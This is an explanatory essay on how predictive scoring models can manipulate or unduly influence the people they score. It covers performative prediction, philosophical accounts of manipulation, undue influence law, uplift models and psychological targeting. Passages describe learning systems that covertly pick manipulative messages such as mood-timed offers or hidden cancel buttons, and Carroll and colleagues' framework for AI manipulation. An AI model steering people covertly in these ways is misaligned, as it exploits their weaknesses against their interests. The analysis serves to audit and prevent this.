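# How predictive models can manipulate or unduly influence the people they score

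## Predictive models and the ways they influence people

A predictive model is a function, fitted to past data, that takes facts about a person and returns a score or forecast. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will soon need to come back, and online shops to estimate whether a visitor will buy. Most of the people scored never see their score, but it can still change what they do, because an organisation normally pays for a score in order to act on it, and that action affects the person scored.

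Steering is any change in people's behaviour caused by a model's outputs, whether or not anyone intends it. Plenty of steering is harmless, and some is the model's purpose, as when a hospital phones a patient its model has flagged and the patient stays well. Other cases look more like manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, or undue influence, in which pressure from a position of power or trust impairs free choice even if nobody lies. Without knowing how a model produces its scores, it is hard to see where any of these effects could arise.

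### How a model learns to score people

A shop might want to predict which visitors to its website will buy something. Marketers call a model that does this a propensity model, because it estimates how likely a person is to do a given thing. The UCI Machine Learning Repository has a public dataset for this task, the *Online Shoppers Purchasing Intention Dataset*. It covers 12,330 visits to a shopping site, of which 1,908 ended in a purchase. Each visit belongs to a different user, and the visits span a year so that no single campaign or holiday dominates the data.

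For each visit, the table lists 17 facts about the visitor's behaviour and circumstances, including the number of product pages opened, the time spent on them, the month, the browser, the region, and whether it was a weekend. An eighteenth column, "Revenue", records whether the visit ended in a sale. The page counts and times come from the web addresses the visitor opens, and according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository they update in real time as the visitor moves between pages. A shop could therefore score a visitor partway through a visit and act on the score before the visitor leaves.

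The notation follows *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2024), a guide for developers. Each of the 17 facts in the table is a feature, and together they form the list $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_{17})$. The label $y$ is the quantity the shop wants to predict, which is 1 if the visit ended in a sale and 0 if it did not. A hypothesis $h$ is any rule that turns features into a prediction, $\hat{y} = h(\mathbf{x})$. For example, a crude hypothesis might give a score of 0.6 to everyone who has spent more than ten minutes on product pages and 0.05 to everyone else.

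Training selects one rule from a set of many such rules, $\mathcal{H}$. This set might contain all linear formulas in the 17 features, all decision trees up to a certain depth, or every setting of a neural network. Specialists call the set "the model", but they also use that word for the single rule that training produces. Below, "predictive model" always means the finished rule.

To choose, the shop needs a way to say how bad a mistake is. That is the job of the loss function, $L((\mathbf{x}, y), h)$. A common choice is squared error, $(y - h(\mathbf{x}))^2$. If the shop gives a visitor a score of 0.9 and she buys, the loss is 0.01; if she leaves without buying, it is 0.81. What the shop would really like to make small is the risk, the expected loss on visitors it has not met yet:

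$$\bar{L}(h) = \mathbb{E}\{L((\mathbf{x}, y), h)\}$$

It cannot compute this, because nobody hands it the probability distribution from which future visitors come. It does have a training set of $m$ past visits with known outcomes. So it replaces the expectation with an average over those visits and picks the rule with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat{h} = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r=1}^{m} L\big((\mathbf{x}^{(r)}, y^{(r)}), h\big)$$

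Here "argmin" means "the $h$ that makes what follows smallest", and $r$ indexes the visits. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, and it is used to train a large share of the predictive models in use, including deep neural networks.

In the shop data, 15.5% of visitors made a purchase. A rule that gives every visitor a score of 0 has an average squared error of about 0.155, because it is off by 1 for each buyer. Giving every visitor a score of 0.155, the overall purchase rate, lowers the error to about 0.131. Neither rule uses any features of the visitors. A trained model improves on both rules only if its error is below 0.131, which requires giving different visitors different scores.

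A low average on old data may also be luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to having each archer in a crowd shoot once and sending the one with the best shot to a competition. If the crowd contains enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by accident and go in place of a good one. Candidate rules are the archers, and their fit to the training set is the trial shot. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the difference between a rule's loss on the population and its loss on the sample the generalisation gap. Developers estimate the loss on new cases with a validation set, a batch of visits that they keep out of training.

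A shop can do all this properly and still learn nothing about how its scores affect people. The sum in the formula covers only finished visits. It measures how closely the scores match the records and doesn't include what the shop later does with the scores. The statistical theory behind it also assumes that past and future visitors come from one fixed distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that this assumption leaves no room for a model that changes the behaviour it predicts. The field that drops the assumption is called performative prediction, after the phenomenon in which deploying a model changes the data.

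### Three routes from a score to behaviour

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. A purchase score that sits unread in a log file is private in their sense. It can alter events once a person or a system responds to it, which can happen in three ways.

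The most familiar way a predictive model influences people is by determining what they see or what terms they are offered. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a certain clip and puts it at the top of the page, which makes a click more likely. A click then looks like a correct prediction even though the placement partly caused it, and the click record alone does not show how much the placement contributed. The same problem arises when a shop shows a discount or a low-stock notice to visitors whose scores fall in a certain range. Sometimes a site displays the forecast itself. Drivers who read that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up, which makes the forecast wrong. Influencing people can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

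Predictive models can also influence people through a third party who acts on the score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, opens with the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as a high default risk. The bank charges her a higher interest rate, which strains her budget, and she defaults. If the bank then checked its model against the outcome, it would count the prediction as correct. If it had rejected her, it would never have learned whether she could repay, and later training sets would contain only the applicants it accepted. The review also describes a medical case in which a high predicted chance of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Both cases are illustrations, and Fybish and Susnjak do not measure how many defaults or deaths occur this way. The size of the effect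 will depend on how much the interest rate rises or how much doctors rely on the prediction.

The video site influences what the viewer notices and chooses, but the bank can harm a borrower without affecting her judgement. She may understand her situation perfectly and still be unable to pay. If manipulation has to work through a person's judgement, then this harm is not manipulation, even when it is serious.

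Some people find out how the scoring works and adapt to it. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital whose model predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge, with extra follow-up care for those at high risk. A patient who knows this may exaggerate her symptoms, or understate how much help she has at home, to get the care. Researchers call this strategic classification, and they usually assume that people change only their features (the facts the model takes in), while the link between true condition and outcome stays the same. Regular customers of an online shop would be doing the same thing if they worked out that abandoning a full basket brings a discount code by email the next day. The scoring rule would have changed how they shop, though it is odd to call them victims of manipulation when they are the ones exploiting the rule. Such behavior can also harm others, since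 a patient who describes her condition plainly may lose out to one who exaggerates.

These routes can operate at the same time, and each can affect the data used to train the next version of the model. Suppose the shop shows discounts for six months to visitors who seem likely to waver, then retrains the model. The "Revenue" column now records what visitors did after the shop had pushed some of them. The minimisation formula has no term for this difference, so the new model treats a nudged purchase as one more fact about the customer.

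### Where the requirement comes from

If nearly every deployed score steers somebody, a ban on influence would amount to a ban on using predictions. European policy takes a narrower approach. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets seven requirements for AI systems. The first, human agency and oversight, is that systems should empower people, let them make informed decisions and foster their fundamental rights, with proper human oversight. The other six cover technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines are not law, but the group turned them into a self-assessment checklist, which it published in July 2020 after a pilot with outside organisations.

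A principle about empowering people gives developers little practical guidance, which Pfau and Jung, computer scientists at Aalto University in Finland, set out to provide. They argue that developers have so far designed empirical risk minimisation for accuracy at the expense of trustworthiness, and they examine what each of the seven requirements implies for the components of the method. They root human agency in the rights to dignity and liberty in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and derive from it the rule that the predictions of a trained model "must not result in any manipulation or undue influence".

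Some proposed remedies change the data, the model or the loss. They include representing different groups fairly in the data, restricting which labels a developer may choose, and adding penalties to the loss for unwanted predictions. For the model, simple rules are recommended, such as linear formulas with few features or shallow decision trees, because a person can see how the features lead to the score. This helps people who want to challenge a decision, but it does less to prevent steering, because even a very simple rule can steer people. An example is a rule that shows a countdown clock to anyone who has viewed the same product three times.

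A more general difficulty is that the rule concerns what happens to people once the model is in use, but a developer settles most of the data, model and loss before then. In the bank example, all three could be faultless and the interest rate would still cause harm. Pfau and Jung recognize this, and also call for human oversight, a way for users to contest decisions, and continued checks on fresh data with retraining where needed. But checks on prediction error would not catch self-fulfilling predictions, because those predictions are accurate. Their case rests on reasoning about design rather than trials with users, so it remains to be shown whether the proposed remedies reduce manipulation.

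Later attempts to make the requirement workable focus more on what happens after a model is trained. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists separate measures on human autonomy and agency for engineers and for organisations. Under the framework, organisations should log the system's outputs and its exchanges with users where manipulation risks may arise, have people review outputs for manipulative effects in sensitive settings, and tell users when an output is intended to influence them. Organisations should also define, for their own context, the criteria that separate legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation, which leaves the hardest decision to the party that gains most from lenient criteria.

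This question also needs to be settled first, because nobody can build against manipulation or audit for it without some test of what it is. The later sections then test Pfau and Jung's advice in the order a developer meets the choices: the label, the training data and features, the loss function, and the particular problems of systems that keep learning from their own effects. After that, they cover who sees the score, how to measure its effect on behaviour, and what the law requires, and work through a court case about a betting company in detail.

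## Deciding what counts as manipulation or undue influence

Suppose a gym chain's app uses a model to score every member each morning. In one version, the app sends a reminder to members who will probably miss their usual visit. A second version uses sleep and activity records to predict when members will be in a low mood, and offers them longer contracts at those times. A third predicts which members are about to leave and hides the cancel button from them. Most people would probably accept the reminder and dislike the other two, but an auditor needs a test that explains the difference and still gives an answer when people disagree.

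Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to consider, and coercion, which leaves her no reasonable alternative. They disagree about what defines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of when and why it is wrong. If manipulation were defined as wrongful influence, the auditor would have to decide whether the gym's offers were wrong before she could call them manipulative, and the word would add nothing to her findings. The philosopher Allen Wood wants "manipulation" to refer to facts about a situation that people can then judge, and most other philosophers share that preference.

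### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account of manipulation, written with software in mind. It defines manipulating someone as influencing her decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is not conscious of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. The weaknesses include biases that nearly everyone has, such as following the crowd, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money, which a firm may find in its data. Deception is one form of manipulation, since planting a false belief is a way to influence someone without her noticing.

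One of their examples is an advertisement for a doctor. They see little to worry about if it gives contact details to visitors on a health website. But they would condemn it as manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advertiser shows it only to people it suspects are depressed, at the hours when those people probably feel worst.

Nagging is hard to fit into the account of manipulation as hidden influence. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month hides neither the request nor the aim, yet people call this manipulative. Peer pressure and many guilt trips are just as open. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, and that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. This may be right about guilt trips, but it doesn't fit the teenager, who never tried to hide anything and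 whose method works because the parent can't stop noticing it. Other philosophers say that the intention behind the influence must be hidden, rather than the influence itself, but the teenager's intention is also plain.

Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, looks instead at the state the influence leaves a person in. In a 1996 paper he argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. On his view, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. An online shoe shop could manipulate a visitor with a countdown clock that makes her think about the deadline instead of whether she needs the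 shoes, and this would count as manipulation whether or not she noticed the clock.

This account covers open guilt trips, because the guilt is excessive, but a parent who finally buys the phone may have no false belief or misplaced emotion and may just have had enough. Noggle's 2025 book widens the account from faulty states to mistakes in general. He now argues that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, a mistake philosophers call akrasia. It is not clear that all manipulative pressure works like this. A parent might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and then it is hard to say what mistake he made.

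Accounts of manipulation also differ on whose standards apply. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as influencer-centred. In the 1996 version, the test is whether the influencer regards the induced mental state as faulty, while others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether it is faulty in fact. The choice matters for software because a model has no views about which emotions suit a situation. An auditor would have to use Hanna's standard or find out what the developers thought.

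Klenk points out in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt, and he identifies it by the influencer's attitude. On his account, a manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. The teenager's repeated requests fit this account well, since the fortieth contains no reason that the first one lacked.

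Klenk first called this carelessness, which invited the objection that many manipulators, such as Iago, plan with enormous care. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk accepts that the word made readers think of lazy people, and he now speaks of indifference to whether the method reveals reasons. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They need not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they don't choose the story for the reasons it gives. The account may still be too broad. Someone who dresses up for a job interview chooses the clothes for their effect, and a good suit is poor evidence of how he will work. Klenk could reply that this is harmless manipulation, or that the suit does give the interviewer a reason, because it shows that the applicant takes the job seriously.

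In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an attempt to influence someone as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage her capacity for reflection and deliberation. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets are a hard case for this definition, because they work on fear and may tell a smoker nothing new, yet it is far from obvious that they manipulate anyone. A defender of Sunstein could reply that the pictures frighten smokers about something that deserves thought, so they may be only slightly manipulative, or not at all. The words "sufficiently" and "to the extent" allow this reply, but they also make the definition hard to audit, because two reviewers could agree on every fact and still set the threshold in different places. Sunstein now doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely. His 2025 book proposes a legal right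 against manipulation, for which he thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate.

Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that any set of conditions captures manipulation. He thinks cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, depending on how many of several features they have and how strongly. If he is right, a developer who waits for the correct definition will never get one. Anne Barnhill offers a more practical suggestion, which is to find the specific feature that made people complain and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. An auditor who follows this advice can use questions from all four accounts without deciding which is true.

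### Nudges, hypernudges and dark patterns

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a deliberate, non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to improve what people choose. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues sort nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct it. In their view, nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they inform people and slow them down, but the cafeteria shelf plausibly is, even though it steers people to better food. The shelf is not necessarily wrong, but its benefit has to outweigh the harm of manipulating people.

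Designers often argue that some influence is unavoidable, so choosing it on purpose can't be manipulation. Something has to go at eye level on a shelf, and a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% fatality rate first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation if they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, a ranking model has to put something at the top of the page, but the firm is still responsible for what goes there.

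A predictive model can arrange the options differently for each customer. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asks what would happen if a cafeteria looked different to every person who walked in. That is hard to do with food but routine on a website. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls such personalised, constantly adjusted nudges "hypernudges".

In one of Susser's examples, Garmin's Connect app detected that someone had taken fewer steps than usual and showed a graph of the drop beside ten tips for healthy work habits, one of which was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Another example concerns Uber, which used to show drivers a coloured map with the exact extra pay in busy areas. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours, so drivers might still head for the red areas out of habit, without knowing the extra pay. Neither example includes figures on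 how many people bought the programme or made the trip, so they are evidence that firms use these techniques but not of how well the techniques work.

Dark patterns are interface designs that exploit users' weaknesses to benefit the site or app, such as a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. "Sludge" is a related term for deliberately making an action harder than it needs to be, to discourage people from taking it. Susser and colleagues accept that some dark patterns openly inconvenience users and do nothing more, and that these fall outside their definition of manipulation.

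### Undue influence and constraint

Undue influence is an idea from English law, and it doesn't depend on secrecy. Judges developed it in equity, the body of law that arose to correct unfair results under the ordinary rules, to undo gifts and contracts people had made under someone else's influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and given her property to its superior. Nobody had tricked her, and the judges did not accuse the superior of seeking personal gain. The Court of Appeal held that the gift was open to challenge because the woman had promised obedience and could not seek outside advice without permission. She lost only because she had waited too long to sue.

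The House of Lords restated the doctrine of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), which concerned wives who had put up the family home as security for their husbands' debts. A claimant can prove directly that someone put improper pressure on her. She can also show that she placed her trust in someone and that the transaction calls for an explanation. That person then has to produce evidence that she decided freely. Evidence that she took independent advice can help, but it is not always enough. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts presume that the stronger party has influence.

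Under the doctrine of undue influence, an auditor looks at a person's relationship with whoever influenced her rather than at what she noticed. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in an early book on informed consent, describe a patient who agrees to take a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He understands what is happening, but they still call it manipulation. The example is a problem for Susser and colleagues because the doctor hides nothing, but it is easy to recognise as pressure from a position of trust. A model's score can add to such pressure when a clinic or a financial adviser presents it as expert advice. English judges developed the doctrine for dealings between people, mostly over property, so it is a better guide to design than to how a court would rule on an app. Consumer statutes also have their own definitions of undue influence.

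Refusing a loan removes an option but, like the higher interest rate in the earlier bank example, leaves the applicant's judgement alone. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation perverts the way she reaches decisions. By this distinction, the refusal isn't manipulation. It isn't coercion either, unless the bank is removing one option to force her to take another. The auditor should record it as a constraint.

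Some cases are hard to classify. Joel Rudinow describes a man who fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer to get into a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is faking, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. He changed her situation without deceiving her, yet it still seems right to say that he manipulated her.

### Whether a model can manipulate without intending to

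Susser and colleagues make intention part of their definition of manipulation, but a gym's model has no intentions in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever increases purchases. The algorithm could end up using the same tricks as a dishonest salesman, though nobody at the company chose or even saw them.

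Few people are likely to be satisfied either by denying that unintended influence is manipulation or by dropping intention from the definition. Philosophers have proposed several positions in between, such as calling the influence "manipulation-like" or holding designers responsible for not taking enough care. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* examines non-accidental influence, a wider category that can include the influence of recommender systems.

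Even among humans, manipulation requires less intent than it seems to. Marcia Baron argues that it can consist of wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets her to do it. Kate Manne imagines a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Klenk's account also applies fairly easily to software, since a procedure that picks messages by sales alone will pick them whether or not they give anyone a reason to buy.

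*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into four parts that an engineer can examine separately. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. It has intent if it can sensibly be described as choosing a behaviour for its effect, which involves no claim about consciousness. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harm is how much worse off they end up. Under the paper's proposed definition, a system manipulates someone if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change that person, intentionally and covertly, whether or not that person is harmed.

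A case can meet some of these criteria and not others. A model trained once on old gym visits has no incentive to change anyone, because its scores can't alter existing records, but the marketing department can still use those scores to manipulate members. A system that learns from each day's sales which message to send does have that incentive, possibly without anyone at the gym noticing.

Intent is the hardest of the four to check. An auditor could stop counting sales that follow late-night messages and see whether the system stops sending those messages. If it does, she knows the system was sending them because of the sales, but whether that counts as intent depends on the definition. She may not need to decide, because the gym can change the system either way.

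### Autonomy at each stage of development

Many objections to manipulation rest on autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions for reasons she accepts as her own. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) divide autonomy into three elements. Authority is a person's standing to govern herself, authenticity means that her motives are really hers, and agency means that she acts with a purpose. They concentrate on agency because decisions are purposeful. To decide well, they argue, people need to develop the necessary skills and have adequate information, real options and the freedom to choose among them. They then divide the development of a system into four stages and attach a question to each point where the system could interfere with these conditions.

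| Stage | What Subías-Beltrán and colleagues would ask the developers |
|---|---|
| The world (deciding what the system is for) | Can it change how users see themselves? Does it make default decisions for them, and with what expected effect? Does it suit all ages and medical conditions among its intended users? Do you explain its limits in terms people understand? |
| Knowledge representation (data and labels) | Do your quality controls cover representativeness and outside factors that might affect the results? Is the range of outputs rich enough for users to define the relevant decisions? Do you say who the system is for, and what the risks are for anyone else? |
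| The model | Can it explain its recommendations so that users can react to them? Can people have the system forget them? Do you optimise it mainly for personalisation? Have you identified all third-party components and their limits? |
| Prediction (the system in use) | Does its field demand specialist knowledge, and do users have it? Can it affect people's data privacy or their freedom to make important decisions without interference? Do its inputs depend on earlier models, and how do you handle feedback loops? |

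Some of these questions would help find problems that someone looking only for trickery would miss. Suppose the gym's model has only two outputs, "will stay" and "will leave". It can't distinguish a member who has moved to another city from one who has injured her knee, so both get the same treatment. Nobody has manipulated them, but the choice of outputs has narrowed what the gym can offer. The question about defaults concerns something closer to manipulation. Its examples are autoplay and endless scrolling, which keep people on a site unless they decide to stop.

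The questions have no pass mark, and Subías-Beltrán and colleagues do not report trying them on a working system. Good answers would not rule out manipulation. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue against Susser and colleagues that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically. Manipulation might even support autonomy, as in the encyclopedia's imagined case of a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from going back to an abusive partner after she has decided for herself to leave. An audit therefore has to examine the influence itself as well as its effect on autonomy.

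### Testing the three gym apps

The accounts above suggest eight questions:

1. Does the system change how a person decides, or only which options she has?
2. Would the influence still work if she knew what the model had predicted and why she was seeing this now?
3. Does it aim at a weakness, or at a time when she decides less well than usual?
4. Does it leave her with a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a distorted sense of what matters, or get her to act against her own judgement?
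5. Did the designers, or the procedure that selects messages, pick this one because it gives her a reason or only because it works?
6. Does she trust or depend on the organisation so much that it is hard to refuse, and can she get independent advice?
7. Does training reward the influence, whether or not anyone intended it?
8. Does it leave her worse off?

No fixed number of bad answers makes a system manipulative. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* discusses the criticism that checklists encourage people to tick boxes and assume they have complied, and recommends arguing over the answers in a group. This is sensible because answers can depend on details that a specification might leave out, as several do in the gym example.

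The first version sends a message such as "You usually come on Tuesdays, and there are places in the 6 pm class." It gives the member two facts, and it would work about as well if she knew that a model had triggered it. She can ignore it if she would rather rest. But five messages a day would be nagging, and "your trainer is disappointed in you" would be a guilt trip. The same sentence from a physiotherapist to a patient who relies on him would be closer to undue influence. A system that learns its wording from attendance figures alone could start sending such messages without anyone at the gym having planned it, so an auditor should read the messages members receive.

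The offers timed to low mood resemble the psychiatrist's advertisement. Predicting mood is plausible. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that described an ability to tell when teenage users felt stressed or insecure, though Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. At the gym, the member can see the offer and the discount may be genuine, but she can't see why it arrived at eleven at night after a week of bad sleep. That makes it manipulative on the hidden-influence account. It is less clear whether it is manipulative on Noggle's account, because the app didn't cause her mood, and one would have to argue that it led her to expect too much of a twelve-month contract. On Klenk's account, it depends on why the gym picked that hour, and picking it because more people buy then would count strongly toward manipulation.

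Suppose the gym sent her a free class instead, hoping exercise would cheer her up. Susser and colleagues would still object. They think even well-meant manipulation harms people, because someone who changes without knowing why no longer understands herself. The gym could meet most of this objection by letting members opt in to mood-based messages and stating the reason in each one. If the offers stopped selling once they included the line "we sent this because your sleep data suggest you are feeling low", that would be good evidence that they had depended on secrecy.

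The third version, in which the gym hides the cancel button, follows from a common way of looking at customers. Greenstein's *At the Mercy of Prediction in the Age of Predictive Models* describes a customer about to leave for a competitor as a risk that a firm can predict and pre-empt. Hiding the button is sludge rather than a constraint, because it makes cancelling harder but still possible if the member finds another way. If the gym hid the button from everyone, Susser and colleagues might class this as open inconvenience, since anyone searching the menus would know that something was in her way.

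The prediction makes the missing button worse, because only members with high scores lose it and nothing on their screens shows that other people still have it. A member may wrongly conclude that the app doesn't allow cancellation, or give up for the evening and pay for another month she had already decided against. Removing the button also counts as manipulation on Klenk's account, because a missing button gives nobody a reason to stay. An auditor can find the problem without establishing intent. She can log in as two members, one the model predicts will stay and one it predicts will leave, and compare the screens.

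## Choosing what the model predicts

The gym app could hide its cancel button from particular members only because the developers had chosen "will leave" as the label. They could have used the same records, kind of model and loss function to predict which members would turn up that week, hurt their backs, or say a year later that they were glad they joined. Each label would give the gym a different list of names and a different reason to contact the people on it.

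Training fits the predictions only to the label, so a model can predict the label very well and still miss what the organisation cares about. Often the organisation has no record of what it cares about, so its developers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. A shop that wants satisfied customers, for example, may only record sales. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary US state, West Dakota, that scraps its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers with a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy, and partly for that reason the roads become much less safe than the state had hoped.

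### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

Suppose a shop can afford to message one of two people. Person A will buy with probability 0.60 if the shop does nothing and 0.62 if it sends the message. For person B, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.30. A propensity model, with "buys" as its label, ranks A first. An uplift model predicts the difference that the message makes:

$$\tau(\mathbf{x}) = P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}, \text{message}) - P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}, \text{no message})$$

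This is 0.02 for A and 0.20 for B, so the uplift model ranks B first. B is the less promising customer, but the message influences B ten times as much.

The two labels lead to very different campaigns. Imagine 1,000 people like A, 1,000 people like B, and a budget of 1,000 messages.

| Who gets the messages | Total sales | Sales caused by the messages | Share of recipients who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
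| Nobody | 700 | 0 | – |
| The people like A | 720 | 20 | 62% |
| The people like B | 900 | 200 | 30% |

A manager who looks only at the last column will prefer the first campaign, even though 600 of its 620 buyers would have bought anyway. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They discuss an example that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors use, deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A weather forecast is enough for that decision because an umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem like this, where one could pick the best intervention without a model of cause and effect. A sales message is different from an umbrella because the shop sends it to change the outcome.

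Uplift is harder to learn than propensity. Nobody both gets and doesn't get the same message, so no row of the shop's data contains a person's uplift. The shop has to run an experiment in which it messages a random half of its customers. It can then train one model on each half and subtract the predictions, or it can construct a label. Let $z = 2y$ for customers who got the message and $z = -2y$ for those who did not. Among people with features $\mathbf{x}$, the average of $z$ is

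$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}, \text{message}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}, \text{no message}) = \tau(\mathbf{x})$$

The shop can therefore replace $y$ with $z$ and minimise squared error as before. Each $z$ is noisy because it can only be 2, 0 or −2, so the shop needs a lot of customers. The resulting model ranks people by how easily the shop can influence them.

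Predicting which people are easiest to influence is often the right choice. A hospital with one nurse to phone patients about their tablets shouldn't have her spend the day calling people who would take them anyway. The patients and the hospital want the same outcome here, and the patients who are easiest to influence gain the most from a call.

An uplift score measures the size of a message's effect but not the reason for it. One customer's probability of buying might rise from 0.10 to 0.30 because the message told her that the shop now stocks the wide-fitting shoes she had been looking for. Another's might rise by the same amount because he is in debt, has been trying to stop buying shoes, and read the message late at night when his resolve was weak. Both get the same score. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to read the message and find out what happened afterwards, for instance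 by asking a sample of high-uplift customers whether they were glad they bought. Developers can also partly account for regret in the label by counting a sale only if the customer keeps the shoes for sixty days. That would help the man in debt if he returns the shoes, but it can't work for products that customers can't return, such as lottery tickets or pizza.

Uplift can also be negative. Marketers call customers "sleeping dogs" if contacting them makes them less likely to do what the firm wants. If the gym reminds everyone that their contract renews next week, some members will realise they no longer go and will cancel. An uplift model for renewals would give these members a score below zero, and the gym would make more money by not reminding them. They would pay for another year because a model predicted that they would leave if they thought about it. It is debatable whether silence can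 be manipulation, but to find this problem an auditor needs a list of the members the gym did not remind, as well as the messages it sent.

### Personality as a label

Psychological targeting predicts a trait, such as how outgoing someone is, and then picks a message to suit it. The best-known evidence comes from three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people, reported by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. Facebook didn't sell advertising by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had "liked" pages that tend to go with high or low extraversion, or with high or low openness to new experiences. They then ran advertisements that matched the trait or clashed with it. Matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

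These percentages are relative. If one person in 10,000 buys after seeing the general advertisement, a 50% increase raises that to 1.5 in 10,000. That may be worthwhile for a retailer, but it is far from mind control. Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018), in *Psychological targeting*, even argued that the findings refute the claim that the method is effective enough to warrant government regulation.

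A more technical objection was that Facebook, not chance, decided who saw which advertisement. The platform shows each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. Suppose 2% of keen shoppers and 0.5% of everyone else click on an advertisement, whatever its wording. If 80% of the people shown a party-themed advertisement are keen shoppers, but only 40% of those shown a quiet one are, the click rates are 1.7% and 1.1%. The party version's click rate is over 50% higher, although the wording had no effect.

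In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general but thought they were very unlikely to explain these results. Several studies using different methods had found the same pattern, in which each version of the advertisement did better among the people it was meant for. If Facebook had found keener shoppers for one version, that version should have done better with every audience. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because a platform can choose a separate mix of people for every pairing of advertisement and audience.

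The reply also encouraged other researchers to use Facebook's newer tools for A/B tests, which compare two versions of an advertisement. Those tools have a similar flaw. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the platform's targeting still delivers each version to a different mix of users, optimised for that version. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), advertisers can still use these tests to predict which version will do better on the same platform under the same settings. But a claim about psychological targeting needs evidence that the wording caused the difference, which these tests can't provide.

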